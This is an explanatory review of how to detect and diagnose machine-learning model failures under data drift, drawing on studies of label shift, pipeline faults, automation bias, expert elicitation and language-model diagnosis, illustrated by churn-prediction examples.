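This is zero only if p and q agree on every kind of customer who occurs in the live data.

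A model can fare better than this classifier, because gains in accuracy on some inputs may offset losses on others. In the earlier example of a shop with 40% inactive customers, label shift raised the share of leavers from 5% to about 19% among active customers and from 60% to about 87% among inactive ones. The model became less accurate for active customers and more accurate for inactive ones, so its overall accuracy was about 83%, close to the 81% it would have had if neither share had changed.

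An assumption can be useful even if it only limits how much P(Y|X) has changed. If a marketer is sure that the share of leavers in each group has moved by at most 5 percentage points, the accuracy must lie within 5 points of the importance-weighted estimate, so between 76% and 86%. The rival's campaign broke this limit by raising the share of leavers among active customers by 15 points. Active customers were 60% of all customers, so accuracy fell by a further 9 points to 72%.

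Some estimators allow the outcomes to change, but only in a specified way, such as the sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) points out that even then, two different changes of the specified kind can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so unlimited input data would not distinguish them. For example, if the features and the outcome are unrelated in the reference data, the share of leavers can double without changing the features.

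In other cases, the inputs differ too little to be useful with the data at hand. The paper calls this weak identification. Suppose 12% of leavers and 10% of stayers use a shop's app, and the shop knows that only the share of leavers can change. If that share rises from 20% to 60%, the share of app users rises from 10.4% to 11.2%. In a sample of 1,000 customers, chance alone moves the share of app users by about 1 percentage point, so the shop could easily miss a tripling of the share of leavers.

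The argument also applies to newer detectors. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that aims to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. D3M samples many alternative versions of the deployed model that fit the training data about equally well. For each batch of live data, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the deployed model, and it raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than almost any it found on reference data. The idea is that two versions that disagree about a case cannot both be right, so widespread disagreement means that the training data no longer support a confident answer.

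D3M raised few false alarms in tests that included heart disease records, microscope images and hospital admissions. But the proof that disagreement reveals a loss of accuracy assumes that the correct answer for a given case hasn't changed since training. After the rival's campaign, all the alternative versions might agree that a young customer with five visits will stay, because they all learned this from the same outdated labels. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise monitors that use no labels for relying on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to verify. Their own method therefore adds a few true labels.

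### Drift without failure and failure without drift

The theory shows what could happen, not how often it does. Studies with real data contain examples of both harmless changes and hidden failures.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's average AUROC over 14 diagnoses hardly changed. However, an average can hide losses. When the researchers simulated a different mix of hospitals, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual diagnoses were more sensitive.

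Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the opposite case by changing the outcomes but not the features of 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Four monitors tracked the features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. None of them moved in any period, which was inevitable because all four are calculated from the unchanged inputs. The test was a worst case, since concept drift often comes with feature drift.

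The share of a typical loss that comes from changes in P(Y|X) matters more. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict outcomes, such as a person's income, from tables of features. They trained each model on one population, usually a US state or a city, and tested it on another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations, and changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of these pairs. This analysis required labels from both populations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, analysed 7,650 pairs and also found that changes in P(Y|X) are more common in tables than in images.

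These results are bad news for a company that moves its model to a new country, but they apply less to a model that stays in one place. In the one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues highlight, between 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and only 13% of the loss came from changes in P(Y|X). This fits the good results of PAPE, the estimator that combines weighting with calibration, on census data from consecutive years.

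Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on which features the model has. Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its predictions were correct for 81.7% of people in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and changes in P(Y|X) accounted for 89% of the difference. When they added a feature for how well a person speaks English, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. Most of the apparent concept drift had been a difference in language skills, which the original features did not include.

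Similarly, if the shop recorded customer satisfaction, the rival's campaign might appear as a fall in satisfaction, which importance weighting could account for. An expert who names a missing feature can therefore make a hidden failure visible in the inputs, provided that somebody collects the feature and its effect on the outcome stays the same.

### Lost interest or a failed join

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues, drops the assumption made so far that the inputs are accurate. Its main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will not renew. One week, the recorded listening activity falls. Either users have lost interest, or a join between two tables has failed and the pipeline has filled the gaps with zeros.

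The researchers write X for the true features and X* for the recorded ones. Three things can change: the mix of users, P(X); the link between their true features and the outcome, P(Y|X); and the way the pipeline records the features, P(X*|X). A failed join directly changes only P(X*|X). But this also changes P(Y|X*), the link between the features the model receives and the outcome, so the fault looks like concept drift even though customers' behavior hasn't changed.

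The shop with 40% inactive customers is an example. Of its 1,000 reference customers, 200 were inactive, and 120 of them left. The other 800 were active, and 40 of them left. If a failed join now records a random quarter of all customers as inactive, 200 active customers are added to the 200 inactive ones, and the records again show 40% inactive. Only 130 of these 400 leave, which is 32.5% rather than the 60% in the reference data. The model predicts that all 400 will leave, and its accuracy drops to 70%, but importance weighting would still estimate it at 81%.

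Leest and colleagues measured such errors in the streaming experiment mentioned earlier, in which either users became less active or a join failed for half of the records. The table shows how far each estimate of F1 was from the true value, averaged over 30 random samples. It also includes results for optimal transport and for both changes together.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
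|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes a population change, and optimal transport assumes that the outcomes stay the same. Each did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was false. When both changes happened together, assuming no change was the most accurate of the three, probably because the two changes had partly opposite effects on F1. The engineer would see lower activity in all three rows.

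### Replaying the fault

Distribution tests cannot separate these cases, but records from a company's own systems often can. For instance, a pipeline can record whether each join succeeded. Leest and colleagues use such records to replay a fault on reference data, where the outcomes are known. They define replays for six common faults.

| Fault | What the company must record | How to replay it on reference data |
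|---|---|---|
| A field goes missing | Whether each value was missing | Blank out the field at the current rate, then fill the gaps as the pipeline does |
| A join fails | Whether the join worked for each case | Do the same for all features from the joined table |
| A daily summary stops updating | The age of the summary used | Replace the features with older stored values |
| A stream of events falls behind | The length of the delay | Remove the latest events and recompute the features |
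| A mapping changes, such as payment codes to payment types | The original code next to the resulting feature | Recompute the feature with the current mapping |
| A new version of the code reaches only some cases | The version used for each case | Assign versions at the current rate and recompute the features |

The population may have changed at the same time, so they also reweight the reference cases. They calculate the weights only from data the fault did not affect, because the faulty features would distort the result. These data can be other features, such as age when the activity table is broken, or the cases for which the join worked. Using only those cases requires that the fault be unrelated to the customers' characteristics.

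Suppose that the join failed for a quarter of the shop's customers and that 30% of the others are inactive, compared with 20% in the reference data. The engineer gives inactive reference customers a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and active ones a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The engineer then marks a random quarter of the reference customers as inactive, runs the model and counts the correct predictions using these weights. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

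| Customers | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy after repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mix (20% inactive) | 70% | 88% | 18 points |
| Current mix (30% inactive) | about 69% | about 85% | about 16 points |

In symbols, the gain from repairing fault j is

τ_j = V(G_E, M_E[j ← R]) − V(G_E, M_E).

V is the model's performance, G_E the current population and M_E the current state of the pipeline. The expression in square brackets means that fault j returns to its reference state while all other faults remain. Engineers can use τ_j to rank repairs.

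### Results on fifteen datasets

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets from TableShift and three that run over time: the music subscriptions, New York taxi trips and Lending Club loans. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* describes the benchmark as 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education and health care, each with a built-in difference between populations. Leest and colleagues added simulated faults and used linear models, tree-based models and neural networks. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 for the classification tasks, in points of 0.01.

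| Data and type of fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Replay only | Replay and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| TableShift, changed calculations | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, outdated values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
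| Subscriptions, changed calculations | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Loans, changed calculations | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was the most accurate in most cases. On taxi trips with changed calculations, its error in estimating the mean absolute error was about 90% lower than that of assuming no change. But simpler estimators were more accurate in both rows for loans. Assuming no change was best with missing values, and replaying the fault without reweighting was best with changed calculations. The combined method was best at estimating accuracy and AUROC on the same loans. Importance weighting was slightly better at estimating AUROC for subscriptions with outdated values.

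An average error of 7 or 8 points for subscriptions is still too large for an engineer to rely on the estimate when checking whether F1 has fallen by 5 points.

The method was better at estimating what a repair would gain. For subscriptions with missing values, the average error was 1.55 points, compared with 2.36 for a replay on the old population and 3.25 for assuming no gain. Taking the current population into account reduced the error for every dataset, type of fault and measure. The errors grew as the two populations became more different. Adding true outcomes to the weights reduced the errors further for F1 and accuracy, so the features alone did not capture all the differences between the populations.

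In another test, four faults occurred at once and the software had information about only some of them. The estimates improved with each additional fault it had information about. With information about only one, the method estimated current performance better than importance weighting did on every dataset and measure. A company can therefore benefit from the method before it has instrumented its whole pipeline.

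### Twelve weeks of subscriptions

Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, while the true outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for many users. Repairing it would have gained little, although the failure would look alarming on a dashboard. A changed mapping of payment methods mattered most that week, and the tests correctly identified it.

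In week 9, the most valuable repair by far was correcting the units of the money features, which a code update had changed. The combined method ranked this repair first but underestimated the gain. Without reweighting, the test suggested that the repair would make the model slightly worse. By week 12, the summaries of listening activity were badly out of date, yet updating them would have lowered F1. The model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the users who left.

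The method failed in week 8, when the model's performance dropped sharply but the estimate did not. The drop was already in the original data, so the simulated faults had not caused it. It happened as the share of users who left nearly doubled within a week. Leest and colleagues do not know why. The method assumes that users with the same features leave as often as before, so a change in P(Y|X) would explain the miss. A population change that the weights did not capture would also explain it.

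### Work that remains for people

The experiments assume that somebody has already identified each fault correctly and recorded the data needed to replay it. The test with partly known faults covers faults that nobody noticed, but not faults that someone mistook for something else. The results therefore show how useful a correct diagnosis is, but not how often engineers would reach one. Leest and colleagues also simulated all the faults, and their pipelines had few steps between the source data and the features. They leave open how much effort the method would take in a real company.

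Data engineers do most of this work. They have to find the fault, perhaps using a causal map, and then specify which features it affects and how to reproduce it. They also have to decide which other data are still comparable. A marketer could contribute little to any of these steps.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their calibration got worse although nobody had changed the models. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. The standardised coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs and from −0.03 to −0.06 for demographics. With only four systems and no experiment, the study cannot show that missing inputs caused the decline, but it suggests that pipeline and workflow problems deserve as much attention as population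 changes.

The values missing from the two acute-care systems were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not come back yet and notes that staff had not finished, so they were not missing at random. Leest and colleagues blanked out values at random in their main experiments, which would misrepresent such a pattern if it affected the sickest patients most. A nurse might know that results are late mainly for patients who have just arrived, and an engineer could then reproduce the fault for those patients only. A test result can also be missing because a doctor saw no need for the test. In that case, the gap contains information about the patient, and filling it in does not correct an error.

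Domain experts are most needed for recognising a real change in P(Y|X), because there may be no sign of it in the inputs or the pipeline's records. The true outcomes for week 8 would not have arrived until weeks 13 and 14. If something like a price rise caused the change, a manager at the streaming service could have told the engineer about it more than a month earlier.

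## How well experts and AI models recognise failures

The value of asking experts depends on how often they are right. For example, a manager who wrongly blames a price rise for a loss of subscribers may lead an engineer to retrain a sound model or overlook a broken data table.

Experiments have tested three separate abilities: recognising that a prediction is wrong, knowing whether the model makes such mistakes more often than before, and explaining why. A doctor may have the first ability without the second, and someone with the second may lack the third. Most of the experiments involve people who use a model's advice, and few resemble the marketer's task of explaining why customers have changed.

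### Noticing a wrong prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw images that explained the predictions.

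Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each model.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations reduced the harm by about 2 points (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), which could be due to chance. They may have helped somewhat, but they probably did not eliminate the harm.

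Automation bias means following automated advice despite evidence against it, and experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Correct suggestions may have improved the radiologists' ratings, so the gap between each pair of figures may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions.

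Recording people's answers before they see any advice avoids this problem. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. The table covers three of those studies and includes only cases where the AI was wrong.

| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
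| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

On cases the AI got wrong, people were right only about half the time even before its wrong answers misled them. Experts may therefore struggle with the same cases as the model, which would limit how many of its errors they can catch.

The dermatology participants, who averaged 15.5 years of experience, kept 85% of their correct judgements when the AI disagreed, compared with 67% in the art study. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31%. Within the art study, the people who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right. Some of the apparent skill at spotting errors is therefore a general reluctance to follow the AI.

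In another of the studies, on logical reasoning, a tutorial made participants' estimates of their own performance more accurate, but their accuracy on cases with wrong advice hardly changed (−1.4 points, 95% interval −8.9 to +6.0). *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, however, reports three experiments with invented diseases and tissue images in which warnings about the AI's errors made people less likely to adopt its bias.

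A model can get much worse while still helping its users overall, which gives them little reason to complain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If people kept responding this way, the AI would reduce their overall accuracy only once it was wrong in about 74% of cases (0.26 × 13.4 ≈ 0.74 × 4.8). For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the figure is about 58%.

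### Labels from people who have seen the prediction

Automation bias also affects the labels that engineers use to check a model. Suppose the accuracy of the shop's email classifier has fallen from 90% to 85%. If customer service staff see the model's answer before giving their own, and overlook three in ten of its errors, they will record an accuracy of 85% + 0.3 × 15% = 89.5%. Collecting more labels in this way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 85%.

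The shop can avoid this by hiding the model's answer until the staff have given theirs. This takes longer than the one-click confirmation that some radiologists wanted, but it produces independent labels.

A company can also measure how many errors its own reviewers miss. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes making an AI system's output worse to see whether users notice. Suppose an engineer plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 35 of them, or 70%. If the reviewers also find 28 real errors, there are probably about 28/0.7 = 40 real errors in total. This estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The engineer has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before somebody acts on them.

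### Noticing that a model has got worse

Even a person who recognises every wrong prediction may not notice a decline in a model's accuracy. A clinician who sees 20 predictions a week would find two errors on average at 90% accuracy and three at 85%. But at 90% accuracy, chance alone produces three or more errors about one week in three. The clinician would need a written count over many weeks to tell the two accuracy levels apart.

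Larger declines are easier to notice, but people may still react slowly. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the share of good advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. This group chose a good move 69.6% of the time just before the drop, 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so the loss came from following the AI.

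Liu summarises such a path as the share of earlier performance that people keep:

FR = 1 − (1/K) Σ max(0, 1 − q_k/q_0),

where q_0 is performance before the change and q_k is performance in each of K later periods. Here the two periods give 20.8/69.6 = 30% and 32.8/69.6 = 47%, so FR is about 38.5%. The improvement between them suggests that people had begun to adapt. But of the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand for a fair comparison, only four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level by the end.

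In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 members of the public search for matches to American Civil War portraits with one of two face recognition models. The old model returned an average of 378 results per search, while the new one returned 20 and ranked correct matches higher. After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one.

| What had happened | Said it had changed | Said it was the same |
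|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| The model was the same | 61.6% | 38.4% |

Participants reported a change slightly more often when the model had stayed the same than when it had changed. Most searches used a different portrait, so the results would have varied even with the same model. Domain experts face a similar problem, because customers and patients also differ from week to week.

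Yet the same participants, who did not know which model they were using, rated the new one as more accurate on average. Averaging many people's ratings can therefore reveal a difference that individuals do not recognise as a change of model.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that people who saw a system's accuracy fall rated the change in accuracy about 0.5 standard deviations more negatively than people who saw constant accuracy. The difference between rising and constant accuracy was about 1.4 standard deviations, so people noticed improvement more readily than decline. If ratings are normally distributed, a difference of 0.5 means that a random person who saw a decline would give a lower rating than a random person who saw constant accuracy about 64% of the time. One rating is therefore weak evidence, but about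 63 ratings from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Finding where a model fails

An engineer who knows a model has got worse can look for the cases it gets wrong. Software can group these errors into slices, but a person usually has to work out what the cases in a slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students saw sets of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each set, the students described a kind of photograph they thought the model handled badly.

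The researchers then looked for new photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice-finding method | 49% |
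| Domino, another slice-finding method | 73% |

Only Domino was clearly better than randomly chosen errors. A description that fitted nearly all the photographs in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. This is because slice-finding software selects errors. If it shows 15 photographs of trains in snow that the model got wrong, it may have left out hundreds of others that the model got right. An expert who blames a particular kind of customer for a model's errors can make the same mistake, so the engineer should check the model's accuracy on all customers of that kind.

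Disagreement between people is a useful warning. Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices that the two methods found, and each gave a different one for 30%.

Practitioners with more experience also miss problems. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 of them to examine a hypothetical image-recognition model before release, and the practitioners overlooked certain types of failure. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misused tools for explaining models and trusted the results too much.

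### Spotting a wrong cue

A model may also rely on a cue that has nothing to do with the outcome. For example, a model that detects arthritis in X-rays might rely on a tag showing which hospital took them. It will do well until patients with the disease start coming from other hospitals.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover such a cue. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew which wrong cues to look out for. The table shows the median ratings for a model that relied on a wrong cue.

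| Explanation | Did not know of the cue | Knew of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more doubtful, but they rejected the faulty model only when they knew about the cue and could see how much the model relied on it. In separate tests on medical images, the highlighting methods marked a hospital tag even when the model did not use it, so they can cause false alarms.

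These results support recording expert knowledge in advance. A radiologist who knows that one hospital adds a tag to its X-rays can tell the engineer to test for it. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a cue is irrelevant ultimately takes domain expertise.

People without that expertise may not object to an irrelevant cue even when they see it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgement, the AI presented five other pictures it treated as similar. If all five had the same background, the AI was probably using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Although an introductory video had warned participants that pictures can be too similar, 40 rated the AI about the same whether or not the backgrounds matched, 14 preferred matching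 backgrounds and only five preferred varied ones.

In all these experiments, people had to work out what a model was doing. A marketer can report an event they have seen, such as a rival's advertising, without understanding the model, so the results do not show that marketers are bad at explaining changes in customers. The results suggest that engineers should ask marketers about customers and test the effect on the model separately.

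### Estimating changes and combining experts

For a scenario, experts have to estimate how the features would change and how uncertain they are. Research on expert elicitation, the practice of obtaining such estimates from people, has long found that experts tend to be overconfident. The ranges they give are often too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should.

An engineer can correct an expert's stated uncertainty by comparing the expert's past ranges with what happened. Suppose a marketer has given ten ranges, each meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, and six of them did. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, while 60% of errors lie within 0.84 standard deviations. The actual standard deviation of the marketer's errors is therefore about 1.96/0.84 = 2.3 times the stated one, and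 the engineer should widen future ranges by that factor. Ten ranges are too few for a precise correction, since the marketer's true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A rough correction still helps, because in the simulation by Leest and colleagues, software could match poor estimates to the right event if the stated uncertainty was high.

Asking several experts also helps, unless they all make the same mistake. If each of k experts has a typical error of σ, and r is the correlation between their errors, the average of their estimates has a typical error of

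σ · √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

Suppose four marketers each tend to be off by 5 years when they predict the mean age of customers. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 2.5 years. If they all read the same market reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is off by about 4 years, and adding more similar marketers could not reduce that below 3.5. The shop would gain more by asking someone with different information, such as a sales assistant. It should also collect the estimates separately so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the others.

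Software should not hide disagreement between experts by averaging their predictions. In the earlier example of a campaign aimed at young people, the mean age fell from 35 to 31.5. One marketer might have predicted a mean of 30 and another 26, each with a spread of 1.

| What the software uses | Bayes factor for the campaign |
|---|---|
| Only the estimate of 30 | about 12 |
| Only the estimate of 26 | about 0.01 |
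| The average, 28, with a spread of 1 | 1 |
| Both estimates, each with half the weight | about 6 |

The average of 28 and the old mean of 35 are equally far from the observed mean, so the average provides no evidence either way. Keeping both estimates gives a Bayes factor above the threshold of 5 because one of the marketers was nearly right. Some elicitation methods also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

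### Language models as diagnosers

An AI model might be able to make some of these judgements instead of an expert. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, made an early proposal of this kind. They argue that most methods for adapting to drift apply a fixed remedy, such as retraining, whatever the cause. Their system, H-LLM, uses a language model to look for the cause first:

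1. A drift test detects a change.
2. The language model receives a numerical summary of the data before and after the change. It suggests several causes, with evidence and a confidence score for each.
3. The language model proposes remedies that fit those causes.
4. The system tries out the remedies on recent data and applies the best one if it beats doing nothing.

In the main test, Rauba and colleagues simulated a model that predicts diabetes. They changed how the outcome depended on the features and corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

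| Response | Two columns corrupted | Eight columns corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 44% | 45% |
| Retrain on the new data | 70% | 50% |
| H-LLM | 93% | 68% |

H-LLM did better because it removed values it classified as corrupted before retraining. In one diagnosis, it flagged a negative insulin value as impossible. A doctor would know this too, but nobody had to write a rule for it, because language models already encode a lot of general domain knowledge.

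The diagnosis is a probability ζ(z) for each possible cause z. Rauba and colleagues measure how certain it is by its entropy:

H(ζ) = −Σ ζ(z) log ζ(z).

A diagnosis that assigns a 95% probability to data quality, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting has an entropy of about 0.23, compared with 1.10 if all three are equally likely. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the most useful diagnosis has an entropy of zero, meaning that it assigns 100% to one cause. But a wrong diagnosis can also have an entropy of zero, so the system still has to test its remedies.

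Label delay makes that last step difficult for a churn model. The simulated faults were also fairly easy to see in the data. H-LLM's diagnoses became more accurate as the corruption became more obvious, and the effects of a rival's campaign may not show up as clearly in the data.

Rauba and colleagues compared H-LLM with other automatic methods rather than with human experts, so their results do not show whether a data engineer would have done better. The results also do not show the limits of today's language models, which are far more capable than those of 2024. An up-to-date comparison would give an AI agent and a group of experts the same incidents, with the same access to records, and check their diagnoses against the known causes.

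### What an AI model can find out

H-LLM made its diagnoses from a summary of the data, but it is also designed to accept background information. An agent with access to a company's systems and the web could look up much of what an engineer would otherwise ask colleagues.

| What the engineer needs to know | Where the information is | Can an AI agent get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a join failed last night | Pipeline log | Yes, if the pipeline records failed joins |
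| Which model version was running | Version records | Yes |
| Whether there was a public holiday | Calendar | Yes |
| Whether a rival is advertising | Advertisements and news | Often, since advertising is public |
| Who received the shop's own discount | Marketing plan | Yes, if the company gives it access |
| Why a colleague chose a threshold | Often only that person's memory | Only by asking |
| What departing customers tell staff | Conversations | Only if someone writes it down or the agent asks |

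An agent could find the rival's campaign without the marketer's help, and it could check for such events every day across all 200 of a company's models. However, the 2025 focus groups found that much of what colleagues know about correct outputs isn't written down. An agent could collect some of this knowledge by sending the marketer a short question and saving the answer so nobody has to ask again.

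Even a more capable AI model would need outside information, since the inputs alone cannot show whether a change is harmful. But the model may find too many plausible causes. In almost any week, a search will turn up a holiday, a news story or a competitor's promotion that could explain a fall in page visits. The model still has to check whether the event came before the fall and affected the customers whose visits fell.

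### Checking an AI model's diagnosis

Automation bias becomes a problem again if an engineer has to approve an AI model's diagnosis, because language models can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures this as false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If an engineer accepts 80 diagnoses and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. In the experiment, false trust was very high when explanations only supported the AI's answer, and lowest when people saw arguments both for and against it.

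Reading the AI model's reasoning may not help much. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read AI reasoning and tried to identify which steps had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 50%. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time, so asking several people to review the reasoning would not be a reliable check.

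An engineer can instead check the facts behind an AI model's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is a failed join, the pipeline's log should show the failure, and the affected customers should be the ones whose recorded visits dropped to zero. If the diagnosis is a rival's campaign, the marketer can check whether the campaign exists and whom it targets. To get an independent opinion, the engineer should ask the marketer what has changed before mentioning the AI model's answer.

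## From expert judgement to a response

Even if the marketer is right that the rival's campaign caused the fall in page visits, the shop still has to decide what to do with its churn model, find someone with the authority to do it, and check whether it helped. The diagnosis is only useful if someone acts on it before the campaign ends.

### Better diagnosis or clearer responsibility

Some researchers think that better methods of diagnosis would help most. Others think that organisations need someone whose job is to act.

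The argument for better methods is that every remedy depends on the cause. Even a company with clear lines of authority will retrain its model on a broken table if nobody knows the table is broken. In their proposal for causal maps, Leest and colleagues argue that a good method would also solve part of the organisational problem, because software that traces a shift to one part of a system also identifies the team that should get the alert. They expect teams to cooperate out of self-interest, since each team would spend less time investigating faults that began elsewhere.

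The argument for organisational change is that many institutions barely monitor their models. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, most institutions relied on ad hoc methods. A senior informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything"; the hospital later settled on a check at least once a year. A better diagnostic method would do little for a hospital that checks once a year. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that staff could act on monitoring more easily when someone was responsible for it, a corrective procedure existed and people were able to interpret the results. This theme recurs across the studies in the review, but the review does not measure how much faster hospitals with these arrangements recover.

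A lot of time can also pass after detection. At Equifax, an instant alert would have saved at most five of the 22 days between the faulty code change and the completed fix. The published dates don't show how much of the rest went on diagnosis, approval or repair.

Whether a company gains more from sending alerts to the right person or from diagnosing them more accurately depends on which step fails more often. Suppose half of the alerts about real failures reach someone who knows the cause, that person names it correctly 80% of the time, and the company acts on 90% of the correct answers. It then responds properly to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of these failures. Perfect diagnosis would raise this to 45%, while getting every alert to the right person would raise it to 72%.

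### From the alert to the right person

An alert should include the context an engineer needs: which feature shifted, for which customers, since when, whether the tables loaded in full, what the company changed recently and which decisions depend on the model. It also needs a threshold. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives as examples a population stability index (a measure of drift) above 0.25 or an accuracy gap of more than 10% between subgroups.

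The engineer then needs to know whom to ask. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a searchable inventory of all the AI tools in a health system that lists the people accountable for each. A tool should have a business owner who knows the clinical work it affects and a technology owner who knows the tool itself. A hospital needs its own technology owner even for a product it buys. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model.

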